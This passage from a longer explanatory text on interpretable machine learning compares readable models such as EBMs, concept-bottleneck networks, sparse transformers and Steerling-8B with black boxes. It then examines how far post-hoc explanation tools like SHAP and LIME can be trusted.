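Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets. They tuned them all thoroughly, trained models 68,500 times and concluded that there is no strict trade-off on tabular data. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, call this strong evidence against the presumed trade-off. They add that two of the additive models gave the best combinations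 of accuracy and readability, including the explainable boosting machine, the kind of model that Amsterdam had already tried in its welfare office. The conclusion is modest, because it means that readable models can match the accuracy of the others on some datasets, and leaves open how much less accurate they are on the rest.

Billa and colleagues tested more datasets but compared readable methods only with one another, not with black boxes. They ran nine methods on 137 regression datasets, where the model predicts an amount, and seven on 79 classification datasets, where it predicts yes or no. The methods ranged from linear formulas and small trees to EBMs and symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits the data.

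In regression, the ranking was stable, with EBMs and symbolic regression at the top, and dataset features such as size and linearity helped predict which method would perform best. In classification, the ranking was not stable, and those features were not useful for predicting the best method. If a bank predicting loan defaults tries one readable method and finds it two points less accurate than a black box, it can't conclude that readability lowers accuracy by two points, because another readable method might do better. The bank has to try several, which takes computing time because the methods that search for especially compact models were much slower to train. Billa and colleagues call this extra time an "interpretability tax", a phrase that other researchers use for lost accuracy.

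### Curves too jagged to read

All these comparisons count an additive model as readable because of its form. Researchers call such models "glass-box" because every part can be plotted. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the curves are often too irregular for anyone to interpret. The plots for pairs of inputs, which look like contour maps, can be so full of sharp local bumps that a practitioner cannot compare them with what is known in the field.

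The number of plots is a problem too. The default setting in Koike's comparison lets an EBM add five pairs for every input. The diabetes dataset has 21 inputs, so the model may contain 105 contour maps in addition to its 21 curves.

In Koike's alternative, each part of the model can only be a single smooth hill or valley over two inputs. The tested version has 15 parts. The table gives the AUC for the three classification datasets and the typical error (lower is better) for two of the three regression datasets.

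| Dataset | Linear or logistic | EBM, single inputs | EBM with pairs | Koike's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic survival (AUC) | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.869 |
| Adult income (AUC) | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.912 |
| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.824 |
| California house prices (error) | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.589 |
| Bicycle rentals (error) | 141.9 | 99.8 | 49.4 | 66.0 |

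Koike concludes that the simple shapes match ordinary additive models and come close to those that include pairs of features. That conclusion is fair for Titanic survival and diabetes, where even logistic regression is within about a point of the best score. On income, the simple shapes score 1.7 points of AUC lower than the EBM with pairs. Their error is 27% higher on house prices and 34% higher on bicycle rentals.

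So a readable model that a busy expert could check in an afternoon can be less accurate than one that someone could inspect only in principle. Much of the difference comes from pairs of inputs. For bicycle rentals, adding pairs to the EBM halved its error, presumably because the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. A model without pairs is easier to read but cannot represent this dependence.

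### Tabular foundation models

Until recently, the most accurate black-box models for tabular data were boosted ensembles such as XGBoost and LightGBM. Tabular foundation models have now overtaken them. Developers train such a model once, on a very large number of artificial tables. A bank, for example, can then give it past loans with their outcomes, along with new applications, and the model predicts the new outcomes without further training.

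The best-known family is TabPFN. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a version with 220 million adjustable numbers, compared with 10,701 in the bank's small network. TabPFN's output also depends on all the past loans that the bank supplies, so an auditor retracing one refusal would have to follow all of those loans through the network.

The main benchmark for models of tabular data is *TabArena*. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, discarding duplicates, artificial tasks and datasets whose inputs gave away the answer. They then ran 16 methods, most with up to 201 settings, and also combined the predictions from different settings into ensembles.

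TabArena ranks methods by Elo, the rating system from chess. A method gains points when it beats another on a dataset. TabArena fixes the rating of an untuned random forest at 1000. If one method is *d* points ahead of another, it should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their comparisons, or about 91% for a lead of 400 points.

EBMs rank in the lower half of this leaderboard. *New LBs*, an undated update to the leaderboard's files by LennartPurucker, a TabArena maintainer, lists 51 entries, with the best EBM 27th at 1280 points. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, which copied the leaderboard in June 2026, lists only the best entry for each family. It ranks the EBM 16th of 18, with 1272 points against 1433 for LightGBM and 1673 for TabPFN-3. Random forests and linear formulas rank below it.

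These ratings count wins and ignore their size. A method that was better by 0.1 points of AUC on every dataset would win every comparison and have an enormous lead in Elo. To find out how much accuracy is at stake, one needs TabArena's other measure, improvability. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) gives the formula for one dataset:

improvability = (method's error − lowest error of any method) / method's error

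For yes-or-no predictions, the error is 1 − AUC. If a method has an AUC of 0.80 and the best method on that dataset has 0.83, the errors are 0.20 and 0.17, and the improvability is 15%. TabArena averages improvability over all datasets. Two methods with improvabilities *I*₁ and *I*₂ have errors in a ratio of roughly (1 − *I*₂) / (1 − *I*₁). The last column below uses this ratio to estimate each method's AUC on a problem where the EBM has an AUC of 0.80. The Elo ratings and improvabilities come from LennartPurucker's files and are for each method's tuned ensemble.

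| Method | Elo | Improvability | Estimated AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealTabPFN-2.5 | 1622 | 5.0% | 0.822 |
| LightGBM | 1446 | 11.6% | 0.808 |
| XGBoost | 1386 | 12.4% | 0.807 |
| EBM | 1280 | 15.3% | 0.800 |
| Random forest | 1179 | 17.9% | 0.794 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 968 | 31.4% | 0.753 |

By the Elo formula, the EBM should beat RealTabPFN-2.5 only 12% of the time and LightGBM 28% of the time. But its estimated AUC is about two points lower than RealTabPFN-2.5's and less than one point lower than LightGBM's. The gain from logistic regression to the EBM is more than twice the gain from the EBM to TabPFN.

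The lead has since grown. In September 2026, Prior Labs reported an Elo of 1910 for the strongest version of TabPFN-3.5 and 1823 for a rival from Google. Its table doesn't include EBMs, but XGBoost appears on both leaderboards, which allows an indirect comparison. On that basis, the newest TabPFN would score about 0.83 where the EBM scores 0.80.

These conversions are rough because the averages mix AUC with two other measures of error, one for problems with more than two classes and one for predicted amounts. A few datasets with very large gaps also raise the averages. The same files include the benchmark's launch results for its 38 classification datasets, where the EBM's average improvability was 14.9% but its median was 8.2%. On a typical dataset, then, the best of all the methods would have scored about 0.816 against the EBM's 0.80. Picking the winner separately for each dataset also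 overstates the winner's advantage, since some wins are luck.

The EBM in the table is a little less readable than a single EBM because it averages the predictions of many EBMs with different settings. If the program averages probabilities, the result is no longer a single sum of curves. The best single setting had a rating of 1241 and an improvability of 16.0%, so using just one setting loses little accuracy.

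Elo can also mislead about the effect of more data. The strongest TabPFN-3.5 leads XGBoost by 513 Elo points on TabArena's 36 smaller datasets and by 960 on the 15 larger ones. But by the improvability figures in the same report, its error is about 14% lower than XGBoost's on the smaller datasets and 12% lower on the larger ones. Larger datasets have more test cases, so luck decides fewer comparisons and the better model wins more consistently, even though its margin is about the same.

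TabPFN's lead on small datasets counts against the argument that simple models have the advantage when cases are few. Its training on artificial tables has already taught it what patterns in data tend to look like, so it uses the bank's own cases only to select among them. Scarce data therefore favors readable models less than it did when complex models had to learn everything from the data at hand.

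Erickson and colleagues included only datasets in TabArena where a random split into training and test cases makes sense, which limits what a bank or a hospital can conclude from it. A bank trains on past years and predicts the next one, and a hospital may buy a model trained elsewhere. On a newer benchmark that also tests these situations, Prior Labs found that carefully tuned conventional neural networks still did best when the test cases came from later dates or new groups, and on very large datasets. This weakens the case for TabPFN, but it doesn't help the case for EBMs, because those networks are opaque too.

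TabPFN can also help build a readable model. Standard EBM software picks pairs of inputs with a quick, greedy rule. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) first fitted TabPFN to the data and used an explanation method to find which combinations of inputs most affected its output. They then trained an EBM with the combinations that came up most often.

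On small regression datasets, with fewer than 2,000 rows and 10 inputs, TabPFN had the best average rank by error of six models, at 1.63. The readable model, an EBM with four borrowed combinations, averaged 2.26 and beat XGBoost, a boosted ensemble, which averaged 3.30. The explanation method only proposes the combinations, so it does not have to be faithful. The finished EBM is judged by its own accuracy, and its computation is open to inspection. Some of the borrowed combinations may involve three inputs, however, and those are hard to draw.

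### What one or two points of AUC cost

On many tabular problems, a good readable model scores within one or two AUC points of a strong black box, though the gap is sometimes three. Whether the gap matters depends on how many decisions would differ between the two models.

Suppose 10,000 people apply to the bank and 1,000 of them would default. Assume that the risk scores of good and bad borrowers follow two bell curves of equal width. If the bank sets its cutoff so that it refuses 10% of the good borrowers, or 900 people, the share of bad borrowers it refuses is Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 1.28), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

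| AUC | Bad borrowers refused | Bad borrowers approved | Good borrowers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 464 | 536 | 900 |
| 0.81 | 484 | 516 | 900 |
| 0.82 | 505 | 495 | 900 |

Losing one point of AUC adds about 20 errors per 10,000 applicants, and losing two points adds about 41. These numbers rise with the default rate. Losing two points adds about four errors if 100 of the 10,000 applicants would default, and more than 200 if half would.

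For a lender that loses $10,000 on each bad loan, a gap of 41 errors per 10,000 applicants would cost $410,000, which may be more than it would spend on checking an opaque model. For a hospital, the same gap could mean 41 high-risk patients sent home. If a two-point advantage is real, it is therefore a serious argument for the more accurate model.

A bank with 1,000 past cases, including 100 defaults, may be unable to tell an AUC of 0.80 from one of 0.82, even if it tests both models on the same cases, because the standard error of an AUC of 0.80 is about 0.027 with that much data. With 100,000 cases, the standard error falls to about 0.003.

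The count also assumes that past cases are a sound guide to the decision. In the pneumonia records they were not, and learning the mistake raised a model's AUC. A fault like the asthma rule can easily affect more than 41 patients in 10,000, and if doctors find and remove it in a readable model, they gain more than the two points they gave up. But a hospital that installs an EBM and never opens its 126 plots loses accuracy without benefiting from the model's readability.

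## Image and language models designed to be readable

An additive model is readable because its inputs have names. The inputs from a photograph are pixels, and a curve for the brightness of one pixel would mean nothing to a reader. Single letters in a text are no more informative. Large neural networks perform best on images and text, so a readable model for either has to contain one, and its designers must choose which part of the network people will be able to read.

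### Prototypes and concepts in image models

A prototype network classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of pictures from its training data. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), a team that included Rudin, introduced the design in *This Looks Like That* and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. It works in four steps:

1. An ordinary image network converts the photograph into a small grid. Each cell of the grid is a list of numbers that describes one patch of the picture.
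2. The model stores ten prototypes for each species, which are lists of numbers of the same kind. During training, the program regularly replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a real photograph of that species, so that a person can look at it.
3. For each prototype, the model finds the most similar patch in the new photograph and scores the match.
4. It multiplies the scores by learned weights, adds them up for each species and picks the species with the highest sum.

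A birdwatcher can see that the model identified a bird as a sparrow because its head resembled the head in one training photograph and its wing resembled the wing in another. Networks that used such image parts as prototypes were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same networks without prototypes, and a few were more accurate.

The birdwatcher can see which patches the model matched, but not what made them similar, because the network in the first step is still opaque. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) exploited this by altering photographs so slightly that people could not see the change. The model then matched patches that looked nothing alike.

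A concept bottleneck model uses words instead of the example patches. The network first predicts a list of concepts that people have named, such as wing colour, and a simple final stage then predicts the species from that list alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) also applied the design to knee X-rays, where the concepts included bone spurs and the output was the severity of arthritis. If a radiologist sees that the model has predicted a bone spur that isn't there, she can correct that entry, and the final stage recalculates the severity.

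On the X-rays, the bottleneck model was no less accurate than an ordinary network. On the birds, an ordinary network got about 18% wrong, while a bottleneck model got about 20% wrong with its two stages trained together and about 24% wrong with them trained separately. Joint training is more accurate partly because the concept values can contain extra information. The number for "wing colour" may also include information about the beak, which the final stage learns to use. Researchers call this concept leakage, and it means the labels describe the values less accurately.

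Mirai, a neural network from MIT, estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from the four X-ray images of a standard mammogram. One part of it describes each image in numbers, and another combines the descriptions in a way that nobody can follow. *AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024) keeps the first part and replaces the second with a readable final stage, a single comparison between the left breast and the right. The new model measures how much the two descriptions differ at each location and bases its risk estimate on the places where they differ most. Radiologists already look for such asymmetry, and the model can mark where it occurs. The researchers tested both models on about 210,000 mammograms from some 82,000 patients.

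| Period | Mirai (AUC) | AsymMirai (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5 years | 0.71 | 0.66 |

AsymMirai achieves most of Mirai's improvement over guessing with one comparison that a radiologist can look at. But it loses five points of AUC, more than a good additive model usually loses on tabular data. Suppose the scores follow bell curves, as in the loan example, and a clinic sets its cutoff so that it calls back 10% of healthy women. Mirai would then catch about 55% of the women who develop cancer within a year, and AsymMirai about 44%. AsymMirai also shows the radiologist only where the breasts differ, and what counts as a difference still depends on layers taken from Mirai.

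### Language models with most of their connections removed

Prototypes and bottlenecks make the end of the computation readable, and a team at OpenAI tried to make the inside of a language model readable as well. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next one. Nearly all are transformers, a type of neural network. A single neuron in a transformer typically responds to many unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons.

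Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made this spreading difficult by removing nearly all the connections. They trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and kept fewer and fewer during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily share a concept with hundreds of others, so training favors representing each concept separately.

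Even such a model is too big to read from end to end, so the researchers looked for circuits, the parts of a network that each carry out one task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, a second program switched nodes in the network on and off to find the smallest set that could still do the task to a fixed standard. A node is a neuron or one of the channels through which layers pass information, and an edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text, so it can't carry information about the case at hand.

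The researchers tested each circuit by freezing parts of the network. The circuit still did its task when they froze everything else, but performance on the task collapsed when they froze only the circuit.

Their simplest example closes a string. In Python, a piece of text that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with a double one, and likewise for single marks. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works as follows:

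1. The model reads the token that opens the string, which shows whether the mark is single or double.
2. Two neurons in an early layer react to it. One is a "quote detector", which is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is a "quote type classifier", which is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
3. When the string is about to end, an attention head looks back over the earlier tokens. An attention head copies information from one position in the text to another. Each earlier token offers it a key, which determines how much attention the token gets, and a value, which is what the head copies.
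4. In this head, the quote detector supplies the key and the classifier supplies the value. The head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type, and the model predicts the matching closing mark.

Here, people can read the computation itself, down to single weights. That gives a better idea of what "readable" could mean for a neural network than two matched images of bird heads do.

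Understanding a second circuit makes it possible to predict one of the model's mistakes. The circuit decides whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The model should therefore treat a long nested list as flat. The model failed when Gao and colleagues tested it on long lists, and ordinary transformers of similar ability failed in the same way.

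The same work has clear limits. The researchers took about a day to interpret each of three circuits by hand, and they had picked those three because they looked simple. The main components of the string circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without knowing the task in advance. They also concede that the circuits are not fully faithful. A stricter test, which replaces the supposedly irrelevant nodes with values from random other texts instead of an average, was much harder for the models to pass.

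### A measured trade-off curve

Gao and colleagues, unlike Gunning, drew their trade-off curve from measurements. They measured capability by how well a model predicts the next token in its training data, and readability by the average number of edges in its circuits. At equal capability, the circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense one.

Among sparse models of the same total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights had both smaller circuits and better predictions, because training could choose those weights from more possible connections. So a developer can make a model more readable by making it larger instead of sacrificing accuracy, at least within the range the team tested.

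Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The gap comes partly from immature software and partly from hardware. AI chips are built to multiply large, solid blocks of numbers, and the scattered nonzero weights of a sparse model do not form such blocks. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Even a chip built for sparse models would need extra space for wiring that can connect any weight to any circuit. The researchers conclude that sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They hope instead to build a series of them up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and to check whether stronger models contain the patterns found in them. That goal is still some way off, because keeping models readable beyond tens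 of millions of nonzero weights "remains a challenge".

They also worry that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, removing connections would produce an accurate diagram too large for anyone to use, much like a decision tree of depth 40.

Small circuits for chosen tasks don't show how much of the whole model can be understood. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied when individual weights matter. Their program sets one weight to zero, records where in a body of text the predictions change, and has a language model write up to 100 candidate rules describing those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". It then restores the weight only where a rule applies. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect there and leaves at most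 25% for everywhere else. It may apply to no more than half of all positions, because a rule that always applies would pass without explaining anything.

The strictest version of the test repeats the scoring on ten pieces of text that the language model had not seen when it wrote the rules.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text, strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
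| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text, and between them sparsity raised the pass rate about sixfold. The paper's abstract reports that 12 to 31% of nonzero weights are interpretable, but only 10 to 15% pass the strictest test. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. Even in the most readable language models, therefore, most nonzero weights have no short description that passes the test, and the descriptions that do pass explain only when a weight matters, not what it does.

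*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists weight-sparse training among several methods of building interpretability into a network. Other methods restrict which features are active or what the attention heads can attend to.

### A language model with named concepts

Guide Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, accepted an opaque interior and built a readable last step on top of it, as in a concept bottleneck. Its model, Steerling-8B, has about eight billion weights. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes how it works. A transformer reads the text and produces a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. In an ordinary model, the hidden state goes straight to an output layer, which gives every possible next token a score. Steerling first rebuilds the hidden state as a sum of three parts:

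hidden state = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + residual

There are 33,732 labelled concepts. Most are topics, such as state elections or Mediterranean cuisine, and about 80 describe tone. The model also learns about 101,000 more concepts that nobody named in advance. The residual is whatever remains. At any one position in the text, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts are active.

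The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the score of a token *y* splits exactly into three sums:

score(*y*) = points from labelled concepts + points from unlabelled concepts + points from the residual

This resembles the bank's table of points. In one example, a user asks whether to put all her savings into one stock, and the concepts that contribute most to a passage of the reply are "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". But while the bank's loan officer can look up the applicant's income, a transformer as opaque as any other computes how active "Risk and Danger" is. Guide Labs acknowledges this and says it does not claim that people can understand the entire model.

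Nobody could label a trillion words by hand, so other AI models did it. One model attached short tags to 44 million passages. A program then grouped the 14 million distinct tags into concepts, and a smaller model learned to apply the concepts to the whole training text. These labels say that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, without saying where. During training, Steerling has to activate the concept for at least one token in the passage. If *k*ₜ is the activation at token *t*, the probability that the concept appears at all is

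1 − (1 − *k*₁)(1 − *k*₂)(1 − *k*₃)…

and training pushes this number towards 1 when the passage has the label and towards 0 when it does not.

The residual weakens the design because information can pass through it unlabelled. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version without a residual, in which every prediction had to pass through concepts. In the later report, Guide Labs explains that it kept the residual because leaving it out reduced capability too much. But the company's February announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Both findings can be true if the residual helps mainly during training or on a few kinds of task.

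### How much the labels explain

By Guide Labs' measure, concepts, both labelled and unlabelled, make up 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to a prediction, and the residual makes up the rest. For a reader who wants reasons in words, the labelled share matters most, and it seems to be much smaller. In *Can You See What's Inside?*, Morishige (2026), an engineer at the Japanese company Classmethod, reports running the model on his own machine and examining the sentence "Python is a popular programming language". Labelled concepts accounted for only 7 to 18% at each token, and unlabelled ones made up the majority. One sentence is a very small sample, and other texts could give different shares, but no larger outside measurement has contradicted this result.

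If that sentence is typical, most of the points in Steerling's table belong to concepts that have no label. Someone has to work out afterwards what those concepts mean. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* does this by checking which words each concept makes more likely. Although the number of points is exact, the resulting name is a post-hoc explanation, with the same risk of being wrong as any other.

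The labelled concepts need checking too, since a label can fit the training text and still misdescribe what the model does with it. Guide Labs tested whether the labels fit the text by showing annotators the words most typical of a concept's passages and asking them to name what the words had in common. The annotators found a recognizable concept in 55% of responses and judged the words incoherent in 17%. In a second round, eight people rated competing names for 34 concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. The AI-written labels averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names borrowed from related concepts between 2.1 and 2.7.

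The labels are mostly good names for groups of passages, but that doesn't show that Steerling's internal number for "sports" stands only for sports. The report gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. The arithmetic would still be exact, but an auditor looking for discrimination would find only "sports". Guide Labs tries to prevent such leakage by feeding the correct labels to the output layer for part of the training. It phases this out towards the end because the finished model has to work without them.

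Changing a concept and observing the output is a better test than naming the concept. When Morishige turned up a concept for legal relations between tenants and landlords, the model's advice on renting a flat changed from location and nearby schools to unpaid rent and eviction. Guide Labs scored texts from 0 to 2 for how strongly they expressed a chosen concept. The average was 0.03 without intervention and 1.07 with the concept turned up, and further training raised it to 1.25. The labelled concepts therefore affect what the model writes, roughly in line with their names. But the experiments cannot rule out leakage, because a "sports" concept with gender mixed in would also produce more text about sports.

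### What readability costs as models grow

Guide Labs' boldest claim is that making a language model readable lowers its performance by a small fixed amount, whatever the model's size. If larger models lost a larger share of their performance, readability would be hardest to justify in the most capable ones. The company trained two kinds of language model at several sizes, each with and without the concept layer, and compared the best result for each amount of computing. The models with concepts improved about as fast as those without and stayed slightly behind. One reason to expect this is that the concept layer grows more slowly than the rest of the network. It makes up about 89% of a model with ten million weights, 4% of Steerling and less than 1% of a frontier-size model.

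These paired experiments cover a narrower range than the claim does. The largest used about 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²², roughly 250 times as many, and there is no matching model without concepts to compare it with. Guide Labs' curve, fitted to the small models, predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling. The actual loss was 2.72, which is slightly worse and means that the model gives the right token about 10% less probability on average than predicted. That is still a good forecast for so large an extrapolation.

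The fitted curves don't show what would happen at the frontier either. Taken literally, they imply that with unlimited computing power, the models with concepts would end up better than the ones without. Guide Labs gives a likely reason: the huge concept library handicaps the smallest models, which makes the later improvement look too steep. But a bias that can make a loss in performance look like a gain could also hide a loss that grows slowly.

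The other evidence is a comparison of Steerling with six open models of about the same size on seven benchmarks. Steerling averages 51.6% and the six average 57.8%. The company bases its statement that Steerling comes within about 10% of models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing on these averages. The last column below leaves out GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Model | Training computing, relative to Steerling | Average score | Average without GSM8K |
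|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

On average, Steerling scores higher than LLaMA2 and DeepSeek but 15.7 points lower than OLMo 2. Its lead over the first two depends on the GSM8K benchmark, where its score rose from 14% to 44% after a final round of training with more mathematics in the data. Without GSM8K, its average is the lowest. LLaDA is probably the most similar model, since it also generates text by filling in masked words, and it scores ten points higher with about twice the computing.

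These results don't show whether or how much the concept layer reduces performance, because the models also differ in their training data and methods. A weak score might come from the concepts or from a smaller training budget, and a strong one might come from better data. The table does show that a language model can send most of its predictions through an inspectable layer and still perform about as well as ordinary models of its size from 2023.

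Guide Labs has a commercial reason to present the loss of capability as small. Eight days before the report, *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced a platform that runs on Steerling, and the company is looking for partners to use it. The report does include unflattering results, such as the residual that the model still needed and a drop in general knowledge during training. Its numbers are therefore more useful than the slogan that interpretability and capability "improve together". Both do improve as models grow, but that does not mean a model can be made interpretable without losing capability.

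Steerling is far less capable than frontier models. The best models of late 2026 complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Steerling gets more than half of a set of grade-school mathematics problems wrong, and it can process only 4,096 tokens at a time, or several pages of text. Nobody has trained a frontier-sized model with a concept layer, and OpenAI's researchers do not expect their sparse models ever to reach the frontier. A developer with a large budget could test the fixed-cost claim directly by training two much bigger models on the same data, one with the concept layer and one without.

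## Tests of explanations given for opaque models

A developer who does not want to pay for a readable design can keep the opaque model and explain its outputs afterwards, as Breiman advised. The two best-known tools for this with tabular data are LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, and SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. Both can work on any model, because they only need to feed it inputs and record the outputs.

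### How SHAP and LIME work

SHAP takes the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction and divides it among the inputs. The rule for dividing it comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised it in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when the inputs in the set *S* have the applicant's values and the other inputs take values from past cases. If there are *p* inputs, the share of input *j* is

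φⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *j*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *j*. In other words, the program fixes the inputs at the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that occurs when it fixes *j*.

Suppose the bank's network uses only two inputs and ignores late payments unless debt takes more than 35% of income. Half of past applicants had two late payments and half had none. Half owed 38% of their income and half owed 30%, and the two inputs are unrelated. The network gives these risks of default:

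| | Debt 30% | Debt 38% |
|---|---|---|
| **No late payments** | 9% | 13% |
| **Two late payments** | 9% | 33% |

The average risk is 16%. The applicant has two late payments and debt of 38%, so her risk is 33%, and SHAP has 17 points to divide. There are two possible orders:

- **Late payments first.** Fixing late payments at two raises the average from 16% to 21%, the mean of 9% and 33%. Fixing her debt then raises it to 33%. Late payments get 5 points and debt gets 12.
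- **Debt first.** Fixing debt at 38% raises the average from 16% to 23%. Fixing late payments then raises it to 33%. Debt gets 7 points and late payments get 10.

Averaging the two orders gives late payments 7.5 points and debt 9.5, which add up to 17. The arithmetic is exact, but the applicant can easily misread it. If she subtracts the 7.5 points for late payments from 33%, she gets 25.5%, just over the bank's limit of 25%. She might conclude that a clean payment record would not have got her the loan. With a clean record, though, the network would have put her risk at 13%, and the bank would have lent.

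LIME instead fits a simple model, usually a linear formula, around one case. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, records the network's output for each, and fits the formula to these outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are slopes that estimate how much the risk changes as each input changes near this applicant.

The result depends on how much the copies differ. Suppose the network's output jumps when debt passes 35% of income and is flat on either side. If all the copies have debt between 37% and 39%, the slope for debt is zero, so debt seems not to matter. If their debt ranges from 30% to 46%, the slope is clearly positive.

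### Explanations that disagree

In this example, SHAP gives debt more than half of the points, while a narrow LIME fit gives it none. Such conflicts are common in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used these tools. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One data scientist described a refused loan for which one explanation counted a past bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it in the applicant's favour.

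The interviewees cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. They did not expect the numbers to match, since a slope and a share of points are different quantities. Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' concerns into measures. One measure, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* inputs that two explanations have in common, so two top-five lists with three inputs in common score 0.6. The researchers compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement across many types of model.

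They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. An organisation could therefore give an applicant a different reason for the same refusal depending on which tool its analyst prefers.

Two explanations can disagree and both be right if they answer different questions. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, trained a boosted ensemble on 20 inputs of pure noise, with so few cases that it learned patterns that were not there. SHAP showed that the model was using the inputs. Permutation importance, Breiman's test of scrambling one input at a time, showed that none of them helped it predict new cases. An auditor who wants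 to know what the model relies on needs the SHAP result, while permutation importance is the right test for finding out what predicts the outcome, as a scientist might want to do.

Other conflicts come from the cases that explanation tools run through the model. SHAP and similar tools mix one person's values with other people's. When inputs are related, this creates people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The training data contains no such cases, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary, and Molnar and colleagues warn that these outputs can distort the explanation.

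*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree more often. This would spare analysts some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, because two methods can give the same wrong explanation.

### The impossibility theorems

The applicant's misreading of her SHAP values is an example of a general problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its shares add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the share it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

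Completeness causes trouble even with a single input. Two networks that use only debt could both predict a 33% risk for an applicant with debt of 38%, and both average 16% over past applicants. Completeness then requires the explanation to attribute 17 points to debt in both. But around 38% debt, the predicted risk could rise with debt in one network and fall in the other, and the bank could not tell from the 17 points which network it has.

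Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen for any share and any behaviour of the model near the applicant, with any number of inputs. Their proof requires a class of models flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces, such as neural networks of reasonable size, and some past cases that lie outside the region around the applicant.

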